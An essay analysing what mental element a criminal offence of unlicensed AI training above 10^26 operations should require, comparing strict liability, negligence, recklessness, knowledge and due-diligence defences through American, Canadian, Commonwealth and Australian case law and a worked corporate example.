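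Public evidence does not yet settle whether developers can build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that a model Moonshot released in July rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks. Both findings show that competitors can catch up quickly, but they are evidence against the threshold only if the competitors used fewer than 10^26 operations. A single model would be better evidence for changing the figure than any general estimate of algorithmic progress if reliable logs showed that its training used 2 × 10^25 operations and it matched the models Congress meant to control on weapons tests.

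## Whether the defendant must have known the threshold was crossed

Suppose unlicensed training above 10^26 operations is a crime, and a company without a licence trains a model for 100 days. On day 98, an engineer's dashboard shows that the run has passed 10^26 operations. The engineer lets it continue, and it finishes at 1.02 × 10^26. The compliance department, using an outdated utilisation figure, reports a final total of 9.8 × 10^25. The chief executive, who ordered the training, reads only that report. If the logs later show that the dashboard was right, the chief executive's guilt depends on the mental element of the offence.

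No court has ruled on which mental element applies to a compute threshold, and nobody appears to have argued the question for AI in any detail.

### Knowing the total, the law and the danger

A chief executive might not know that a model's training compute passed 10^26 operations, that the law sets a limit at that figure, or that the model could be dangerous. Ignorance of the limit or the danger would rarely be a defence, so the main dispute is over whether the defendant must have known that the compute passed that figure.

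In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), prosecutors charged a company with shipping acids without describing them as corrosive on the shipping papers. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates" the shipping regulations. The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove the company knew about the regulation, because people who deal in dangerous materials can expect to be regulated. But a shipper who honestly thought the acid was distilled water would not be guilty. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who saw the figure of 1.02 × 10^26 but had never heard of the threshold would normally be guilty.

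Congress can make ignorance of the law a defence by using the word "wilfully", as it once did for structuring cash deposits. The Constitution also protects some people who had no reason to suspect they had a legal duty. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a woman who had not registered with the Los Angeles police as a felon, because nothing about living in the city would have alerted her to the requirement. A company that spends $100 million or more on a training run could hardly make the same argument.

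If the offence depends on the number of operations used to train a model, prosecutors don't have to prove that the model was dangerous, so they don't have to prove that anyone knew it was. A chief executive's sincere belief that the model was harmless would therefore not help the defence.

Mistakes about the counting rule are harder to classify. Suppose the main run used 9.6 × 10^25 operations and post-training used 6 × 10^24, and the chief executive knew both figures but thought the law did not count post-training. The U.S. Supreme Court drew a relevant distinction in *Rehaif v. United States* (2019). Hamid Rehaif stayed in the United States on a student visa after his university dismissed him, and he fired two guns at a shooting range. Federal law bars people who are in the country unlawfully from possessing guns. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his immigration status,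 even though that status is a legal question. Ignorance of the gun law would not have excused him, but a mistake about a separate area of law could mean that he misunderstood what he was doing.

The chief executive's mistake concerns a definition in the criminal statute itself, so a court would probably treat it as ignorance of the law. The defence could reply that someone who misunderstands the definition of training compute doesn't know that training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. A statute could prevent this dispute by requiring that the defendant knew what operations were performed, and by providing that a mistake about which operations count is no defence.

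### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability for the number of operations, the chief executive's reliance on the report would be no excuse. Supporters could first point out that developers control the measurement. A company decides what its software logs, who checks the figures and when the run stops. It can also pause the run at 9.5 × 10^25 operations to recount.

A developer can also leave a margin below the threshold. Suppose errors are normally distributed and the developer wants no more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the threshold by mistake. It would need to plan to stop at about 9.4 × 10^25 operations if its estimates have a standard error of 2 per cent, or about 8.7 × 10^25 if the standard error is 5 per cent. Better measurement would let it train for longer, so strict liability would reward developers that invest in counting accurately.

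A rule that excused ignorance might discourage companies from measuring their training compute. If executives could go to prison only if they knew the total, a company would have a reason not to calculate it, or to keep the result from senior staff. A rival that counted carefully and stopped before the threshold would lose business to that company.

American courts have accepted similar reasoning for public welfare offences, which regulate things that can harm many people. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), the Supreme Court held that people who sold drugs without the required paperwork could be guilty of an offence carrying up to five years in prison, even if they did not know that the law classed those drugs as narcotics. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that people who possessed unregistered hand grenades knew the grenades were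 unregistered.

The Court has also applied this approach to executives. Joseph Dotterweich was president of a Buffalo drug company that shipped mislabelled and adulterated medicine. The Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), though nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, after inspectors found rodents in a warehouse. Park said he had left sanitation to his subordinates. The Court held that prosecutors had to show he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had failed to do so. Park could have defended himself by showing he was powerless to prevent it.

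The chief executive in the example could have ordered a recount or stopped the run, so *Park* supports a conviction. But Park was fined only $250 in total, and Dotterweich was fined and put on probation. Executives have occasionally been jailed under the same doctrine. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of an egg company whose products had caused a salmonella outbreak. The Sanders-Casar bill has a far longer maximum sentence of 20 years, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026).

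*Freed* is also less helpful to prosecutors than it first appears. The defendants knew they had grenades and did not have to know that the grenades were unregistered. The equivalent in AI is an executive who knows a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations but wrongly thinks the company has a licence. Our chief executive was mistaken about the size of the run, which is more like not knowing an object is a grenade.

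Alcohol limits give more direct support for not requiring knowledge that the threshold was crossed. Prosecutors generally don't have to prove that a driver knew the exact alcohol level, and a sincere guess of 0.07 per cent is no defence when the true figure is 0.09. But the driver knows about the drinking and that it makes driving dangerous. A developer also knows that it is training a large model, but that alone does not show that it is doing anything wrong.

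### The case for requiring knowledge

The leading U.S. Supreme Court case on mistakes about a regulated object is *Staples v. United States* (1994). Police found an AR-15 rifle at Harold Staples's home. The standard civilian version fires one shot for each pull of the trigger, but someone had filed away a metal stop on this one and fitted parts from a military rifle. When federal agents tested it, it fired more than one shot with a single pull. That made it a machine gun, and possessing an unregistered one carried up to ten years in prison. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically while he owned it.

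The statute in Staples v. United States did not mention knowledge. The trial judge told jurors it was enough that Staples knew he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction by seven votes to two, holding that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made the rifle a machine gun. The Court reasoned that people in the United States have long owned guns lawfully, so a gun owner has less reason than a grenade owner to suspect he is committing a serious crime. It added that the long maximum sentence suggested Congress had not meant to punish innocent mistakes.

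One of the Court's examples resembles a compute threshold. The Court considered a law that would make it a crime to drive a car without a working emissions control system. It said it would hesitate to assume that Congress wanted to imprison an owner whose car's emissions, without the owner's knowledge, began to exceed the legal limits between inspections. The chief executive in the AI example is in much the same position, except that a company can check its compute total every day.

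In other cases, the Supreme Court has focused on the fact that made the conduct criminal. Federal law punishes people who "knowingly" ship sexually explicit images of children. In *United States v. X-Citement Video, Inc.* (1994), the Court held that the defendant had to know the performer was a minor, although the most natural grammatical reading applied "knowingly" only to the shipping. The performer's age made the shipment a crime. The Court reached a similar result in *Rehaif* because owning a gun can be entirely innocent, and only Rehaif's immigration status made it a crime.

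If unlicensed training is lawful up to 10^26 operations, only the total separates the crime from ordinary business. The same engineers could lawfully use the same chips and data to train a model with 9.8 × 10^25 operations. If the statute did not mention knowledge, an American court would therefore probably require proof that the defendant knew the training had exceeded the threshold, especially if the maximum sentence were long.

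Prosecutors could reasonably reply that rifles are common household possessions, whereas only a few well-advised companies train models near 10^26 operations, and those companies already face special reporting laws. On this view, such a company is more like a shipper of acid than a rifle owner. But *Staples* rejected the idea that regulation alone is enough to remove the need to prove a mental element. The Court pointed to an earlier case in which prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew a food stamp transaction was unauthorised, even though food stamps were heavily regulated.

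It may also matter how easily the defendant could have checked whether training had crossed the threshold. A note in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Xcitement Video Footnotes* contrasts producers of illegal images, who can ask performers their age, with distributors, who see only the pictures. Distributors are more likely to make reasonable mistakes. A developer that runs its own training resembles the producer, because it can measure the total directly. A company that continues training another company's published model is more like the distributor, because it may have no access to the first company's logs. A statute could reasonably be stricter about a company's own training than about training done by others.

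Federal gun law also has a limit that depends on a measurement, since a shotgun generally must be registered if its barrel is shorter than 18 inches. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1432* describes a disagreement among appeals courts after *Staples*. Several extended the *Staples* knowledge requirement to silencers or short-barrelled weapons, while two others declined to apply it to some weapons covered by the same statute. So even within gun law, *Staples* did not settle how much a defendant must know about every measured feature.

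Another reason to require knowledge is that people may otherwise avoid lawful conduct close to a limit. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), two doctors challenged their convictions for prescribing drugs outside their authority. The rules on valid prescriptions were vague, and the U.S. Supreme Court worried that fear of prison would discourage doctors from giving lawful treatment near the line. It held that once a doctor produced evidence of authorisation, prosecutors had to prove that the doctor knew or intended that the prescription was unauthorised. A clear compute threshold leaves less doubt than a vague prescription rule, but uncertain measurements could still make companies stop well below it. Some supporters of a threshold would welcome that caution, while others might rather lower the threshold openly than rely on fear for the same effect.

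If a compute statute prohibited "knowingly" training above 10^26 operations "except as authorised", *Ruan* suggests that once an executive raised the issue of authorisation, prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew there was no valid licence. If the statute did not mention knowledge, *Freed* would support a conviction without that proof.

Jurors can infer knowledge from circumstantial evidence even when a defendant denies it. Such evidence might include meeting minutes, records of who opened the compute dashboard, or a message asking how to describe the overrun. Congress could also expressly remove the knowledge requirement. In *Staples*, the Court was deciding what Congress had probably meant, and did not hold that the Constitution always requires knowledge of every element.

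### Why drug weights are different

Federal drug cases seem to offer the clearest precedent for strict liability about a number. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Collazo* (2020), five members of the Mexican Mafia, a prison gang, challenged jury instructions about the drugs they had conspired to distribute in California prisons. The quantities affected their sentences, because distributing at least 50 grams of methamphetamine carries a minimum of ten years, and at least 100 grams of a mixture containing heroin carries a minimum of five.

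The court held, by six votes to five, that prosecutors must prove the type and weight of the drug beyond reasonable doubt, but not that the defendant knew either. It said that every other federal appeals court to consider the question of knowledge had reached the same conclusion. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Determining Amount of Controlled Substance* includes a statement that the defendant need not have known the quantity. Australia's federal Criminal Code takes a similar approach to importing commercial quantities of drugs.

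*Collazo* shows that proving a fact and proving that the defendant knew it are separate requirements. *Apprendi* and *Alleyne* require a jury to find the facts that raise a sentence, but don't determine what the defendant must have known.

But the court's main reason for not requiring knowledge of the weight would not apply to most compute offences. A dealer who misjudges the weight still knows distributing the drug is wrong, whereas a developer who thinks the total is 9.8 × 10^25 believes the training is lawful. For this reasoning, the court relied partly on *Dean v. United States* (2009), in which a gun went off accidentally during a bank robbery. The Supreme Court upheld a longer minimum sentence without proof that the robber meant to fire, because he was already committing a crime.

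The majority also relied on the wording of the drug statute. One subsection prohibits "knowingly or intentionally" distributing drugs, and a separate one lists the weights and punishments. Elsewhere in that list, Congress added a second knowledge requirement for people who use poison on federal land while committing a drug offence. The majority inferred that Congress had deliberately left such a requirement out of the weight provisions. If a compute statute instead made it a crime to "knowingly train a model with more than 10^26 operations", the natural reading would be that the developer had to know that the training exceeded that number of operations, as well as that it was training a model.

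*Collazo* would be a better precedent for a statute with two figures. Suppose all unlicensed training above 10^25 operations carried up to five years in prison, and training above 10^26 carried up to ten. A chief executive who believed the total was 9.8 × 10^25 would know that the company was well above the lower figure. Prosecutors could argue that the executive took the risk of a longer sentence. They could not argue this about someone who mistakenly believed the total was 9.8 × 10^24, which is below both figures.

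The rule has serious critics even in drug cases. Judge William Fletcher, writing for the five dissenters in *Collazo*, argued that a fact that greatly increases the punishment creates a more serious crime, and that the defendant should have to know about it. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *United States v. Collazo Brief* (2020) makes the related argument that the mental element keeps punishment proportionate as well as protecting the innocent. If courts adopted that view, a developer who knowingly passed 10^25 operations could avoid the ten-year maximum by raising doubt about whether it knew it had passed 10^26.

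### Recklessness and negligence

A legislature could require recklessness or negligence, which fall between knowledge and strict liability. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They are negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Both require a gross departure from how a reasonable person would behave, so a small arithmetic mistake would not usually be enough.

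If the offence required recklessness, the chief executive's understanding of the report would matter. The report's figure is 2 per cent below the threshold, so if such estimates had a standard error of 5 per cent, there was roughly a one in three chance that the true total was above 10^26. If the chief executive knew that, a jury could easily call it a substantial risk, and finishing the model on time would be a poor justification for taking it. If the standard error was 1 per cent, the chance was only about 2 per cent, and a conviction would be much less likely. A chief executive who never considered the possible error in the estimate would not be reckless, however careless that was.

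The recklessness standard reported for the Sanders-Casar bill weakens the case for strict liability, because someone who suspects that the compute total is over the threshold can't escape liability by not checking. It still protects an executive who honestly relied on a careful count that turned out to be wrong.

A negligence standard would also cover the chief executive who never thought about the risk. Jurors would ask what a reasonable chief executive would have done with an estimate so close to a criminal limit. A reasonable one would probably at least have asked how accurate the estimate was and whether it matched the engineers' records. This standard gives executives a strong reason to set up good reporting, but it also allows a prison sentence for someone who did not realise anything was wrong. Judging what was reasonable would be difficult at first, because companies have no long-established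 practice for counting operations near a criminal threshold.

In the United States, Congress would need to write the negligence standard into the statute. In *Ruan*, the government proposed convicting doctors who had not made an objectively reasonable effort to follow the rules. The Supreme Court rejected this test because it depended on what a hypothetical reasonable doctor would have thought, while the statute required the defendant to act "knowingly or intentionally". If a compute statute said "knowingly", a court would be unlikely to let prosecutors prove only that the defendant had failed to take reasonable care.

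### Due diligence defences

Canada's usual rule for regulatory offences excuses defendants who can prove that they took reasonable care. It comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). A company the city had hired to dispose of its rubbish caused pollution by piling waste over freshwater springs and to within twenty feet of a creek. The city said that the contractor was responsible. The Court ordered a new trial, at which the city could try to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

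Justice Dickson divided offences into three classes. For true crimes, prosecutors must prove a mental element such as intention or recklessness. For most regulatory offences, they must prove the prohibited act beyond reasonable doubt, but defendants can avoid conviction by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that they took reasonable care or made a reasonable mistake of fact. Canadian lawyers call this "strict liability", although it is less strict than the American rule of the same name. For the third class, "absolute liability" offences, taking reasonable care is no defence.

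Dickson found the main arguments for absolute liability weak. Supporters thought it would make people more careful and save courts from investigating what thousands of minor offenders were thinking. He replied that nobody had shown that it produced greater care, and that a person already taking every reasonable precaution might have nothing more to do. Courts would often hear evidence of care at sentencing anyway. The argument about caseloads is even weaker for AI, because few companies can train models using more than 10^26 operations. The argument about care is somewhat stronger, because a developer that has already measured carefully can still plan a smaller run.

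Canadian speeding cases show how the rule might apply to a faulty count. In *R. v. Hickey* (1976), an Ontario driver proved that his speedometer was faulty. One court accepted his reasonable mistake as a defence, but a higher court restored his conviction because it considered speeding an absolute liability offence. The Quebec Court of Appeal has since held that Quebec drivers charged with speeding can rely on a reasonable mistake. The defendant in that case also blamed his speedometer, but the trial judge had considered and rejected his explanation. The court allowed the prosecution's appeal against an order for a new trial and sent the case for sentencing.

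A developer would need more than a wrong figure on a screen to establish a defence. Alexi's *The defence of a corporation* quotes Dickson, who wrote that an employer should have a proper system to prevent the offence and take reasonable steps to make it work. The people who direct the company must have taken that care themselves. For compute, a good system might compare the compliance report with the training logs every day, pause the run when the two disagree, and require engineers to report any total above 9.5 × 10^25. The company in the example would probably fail this test because its report used old data and nobody compared it with the dashboard. It would have a better defence if it had set up an alarm properly but the engineer had deliberately disabled it.

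Judges should not treat the mistake itself as proof of carelessness. *The Due Diligence Defence*, a later article on the Canadian rule, examines how courts use hindsight to judge systems that businesses designed for hazards they had not yet seen. A developer would have similar trouble anticipating how new chips or training software might distort a count of training compute.

In the *B.C. Motor Vehicle Reference* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada held that combining absolute liability with possible imprisonment violates the Charter of Rights. The law in question imposed at least seven days in jail for driving while suspended or prohibited, even if the driver did not know of the suspension. In *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), the court narrowly allowed a law to require defendants to prove due diligence for an advertising offence with a maximum sentence of five years. That precedent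 might support the same burden for a compute offence with a similar maximum, but an offence that carried 20 years would look much more like a true crime.

An American statute could probably place the same burden on developers. Under *Patterson*, prosecutors would have to prove that the total exceeded 10^26, but the statute could require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. A court would be less likely to accept that burden if the statute also made carelessness an element of the crime, since prosecutors must prove every element.

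The Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries and territories, took a view closer to strict liability in *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1984). Part of a temporary structure on a building site had collapsed, and prosecutors charged people involved in the work with deviating materially from the approved plans. The offence carried up to three years in prison. The Privy Council held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the defendants knew a deviation was material.

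In *Gammon*, the court presumed that every crime requires a mental element, and said that the presumption is especially strong for "truly criminal" offences. It could be displaced only if the statute clearly or necessarily had that effect, the subject was a matter of social concern such as public safety, and strict liability would encourage people to be more vigilant. A compute offence would fit the public safety condition. Strict liability is less certain to make developers more vigilant, but it could plausibly lead them to count compute more accurately and leave larger safety margins. Prosecutors would therefore have a better argument under *Gammon* than under *Staples*, although a 20-year maximum sentence would make the offence look truly criminal.

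Australia's High Court was more protective of the defendant in *He Kaw Teh v The Queen* (1985). Customs officers at Melbourne airport found heroin in a false bottom of a traveller's bag. Importing it was punishable by life imprisonment. The court considered the statute's wording, its subject and whether strict liability would help to enforce it, and held that prosecutors had to prove a guilty state of mind. Punishing a traveller who did not know about the drugs would not make other travellers more careful in any useful way. A developer can do much more to avoid crossing the threshold by accident, but a severe sentence would still be a reason to require a mental element.

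For less serious offences, Australian law often allows a defence of honest and reasonable mistake. In *Proudman v Dayman* (1941), a case about letting an unlicensed person drive, the High Court recognised that a reasonable belief that the driver had a licence could be a defence. Under *He Kaw Teh*, once there is evidence of such a mistake, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. An Australian chief executive could therefore point to the compliance report, and prosecutors would have to prove that relying on it was dishonest or unreasonable, whereas a Canadian chief executive would have to prove that relying on it was reasonable.

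A legislature could also keep strict liability but limit the punishment to fines. This would remove the most serious objection, that someone could go to prison for an honest mistake. The fine would have to be large enough to matter to a company that had spent $100 million or more on training, and smaller if the company promptly reported the overrun. But a fine without proof of fault would work much like the civil penalties that states already use, so the legislature would gain little from making it criminal unless it wanted the stigma of a conviction.

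### What a company knows

Federal prosecutors can usually convict a company through one employee. Under a rule that the Supreme Court approved in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company is responsible for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. If the engineer knew that the total had passed 10^26 and continued the run to finish the company's model, the engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, and the false report would not protect the company.

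Traditionally, a company had the required mental element under English law only if someone who represented its directing mind had it. Parliament has since widened the rule to cover senior managers, at least for economic crimes. If an offence required knowledge, an ordinary engineer's knowledge might still not be enough to convict a British company.

The chief executive is a separate defendant from the company, and the engineer's knowledge doesn't become the chief executive's. Prosecutors could try to prove wilful blindness, which courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. The usual American definition comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil case about a company that copied a patented deep fryer and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability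 that a fact exists, and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

Reading the wrong report would not satisfy that test. A chief executive who told engineers, "Don't send me the dashboard after Friday", because the total was likely to pass 10^26 that weekend, probably would. The doctrine therefore covers the worst cases of deliberate ignorance without strict liability. It does not cover an executive who was merely careless, or who suspected an overrun but took no active step to avoid confirming it.

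Sometimes no single person at the company knows enough to be guilty of the offence. For example, an engineer might know that the training run used 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold, but believe that the company had a licence. The chief executive might know that it had no licence but believe a report that put the total below the threshold. If the offence requires knowing both that the threshold was crossed and that the company had no licence, neither person is guilty.

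In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved a trial judge's instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the required reports. The appeals court reasoned that a company should not escape liability by dividing information among its staff. In the AI company's case, the same instruction would let jurors combine the engineer's knowledge of the total with the chief executive's knowledge of the missing licence.

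Other courts have been cautious about combining employees' knowledge to convict or penalize a company. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let jurors infer a company's guilty state of mind from separate pieces of innocent knowledge. In the Bank of New England case, prosecutors also had evidence beyond scattered information, including signs that staff had ignored their reporting duties. A compute statute should therefore say whether prosecutors may combine employees' knowledge. It would be fairer to allow this only for the company's own liability, and only if the company had failed to maintain a reasonable system for passing the information on.

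Conspiracy charges would raise a similar problem for individuals. In *United States v. Feola* (1975), the Supreme Court held that people who conspired to assault someone did not have to know that he was a federal officer, because the crime of assaulting an officer did not require that knowledge either. But the Court left open whether people could be guilty of conspiracy if they agreed to do something that seemed innocent but turned out to break a strict liability law, like two people who agree to drive down a road and pass a red light that neither has noticed. Executives who agreed to train a model with 9.8 × 10^25 operations but ended up using 1.02 × 10^26 would be in that position. They could challenge a conspiracy charge even if the completed offence used strict liability.

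### Four wordings applied to one company

This analysis applies four versions of the offence to the original example. It assumes that the statute covers anyone who directs or carries out the training, that everyone involved knew there was no licence, and that the jury is sure the total was 1.02 × 10^26. It also assumes that the engineer trusted the dashboard and that the chief executive had no warning that the report might be wrong.

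| Defendant | Strict liability | Negligence | Recklessness | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty in federal court, through the engineer |
| Engineer | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Chief executive | Guilty | Probably guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Under strict liability, all three are guilty because the run passed 10^26. A technician who replaced faulty chips on day 99 without ever seeing a count might be guilty too. A legislature that chose strict liability should borrow the test from *Park* and restrict individual liability to people with the authority to stop the run. That would still cover the chief executive, but the engineer only if the engineer could have stopped the run.

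Under negligence, the chief executive's guilt depends on whether jurors think it was reasonable to rely on a single report that put training compute 2 per cent below the limit. A conviction is likely if the report gave no margin of error and nobody had checked its figure against the logs. If an independent auditor had confirmed the figure and put the error at less than 1 per cent, relying on it would probably have been reasonable. The engineer knew the threshold had been crossed and is guilty, because knowledge also satisfies the less demanding negligence standard.

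A recklessness standard protects the chief executive only because we have assumed there was no warning. An email explaining that recent reports had been wrong by 5 per cent would probably change the result. A jury could easily find the engineer reckless, because the engineer knew the run was passing the threshold and continued it anyway.

If the offence required knowledge, prosecutors would need to show what the engineer believed during the last two days of training. Looking at the dashboard for the first time on day 101 would not be enough. The engineer might also have distrusted the dashboard. If it had a standard error of 5 per cent, a reading of 1.02 × 10^26 would mean only about a two in three chance that the total had passed the threshold. Later analysis of the logs could prove the true total beyond reasonable doubt without proving that the engineer had been sure of it at the time.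 In that case, the engineer could be acquitted of crossing the threshold knowingly but convicted of crossing it recklessly.

 The company would probably escape the knowledge version too, unless another employee had been sure.

The compliance officer who wrote the report did not direct or carry out the training, so none of the four versions directly covers the officer. Prosecutors could charge the officer with helping the others, but an accomplice generally has to know the facts that make the conduct a crime. An officer who used an old utilisation figure by mistake would lack that knowledge, but one who had seen the dashboard and chose the old figure to keep the run going would have it. That officer could be guilty even though the chief executive who trusted the report was not.
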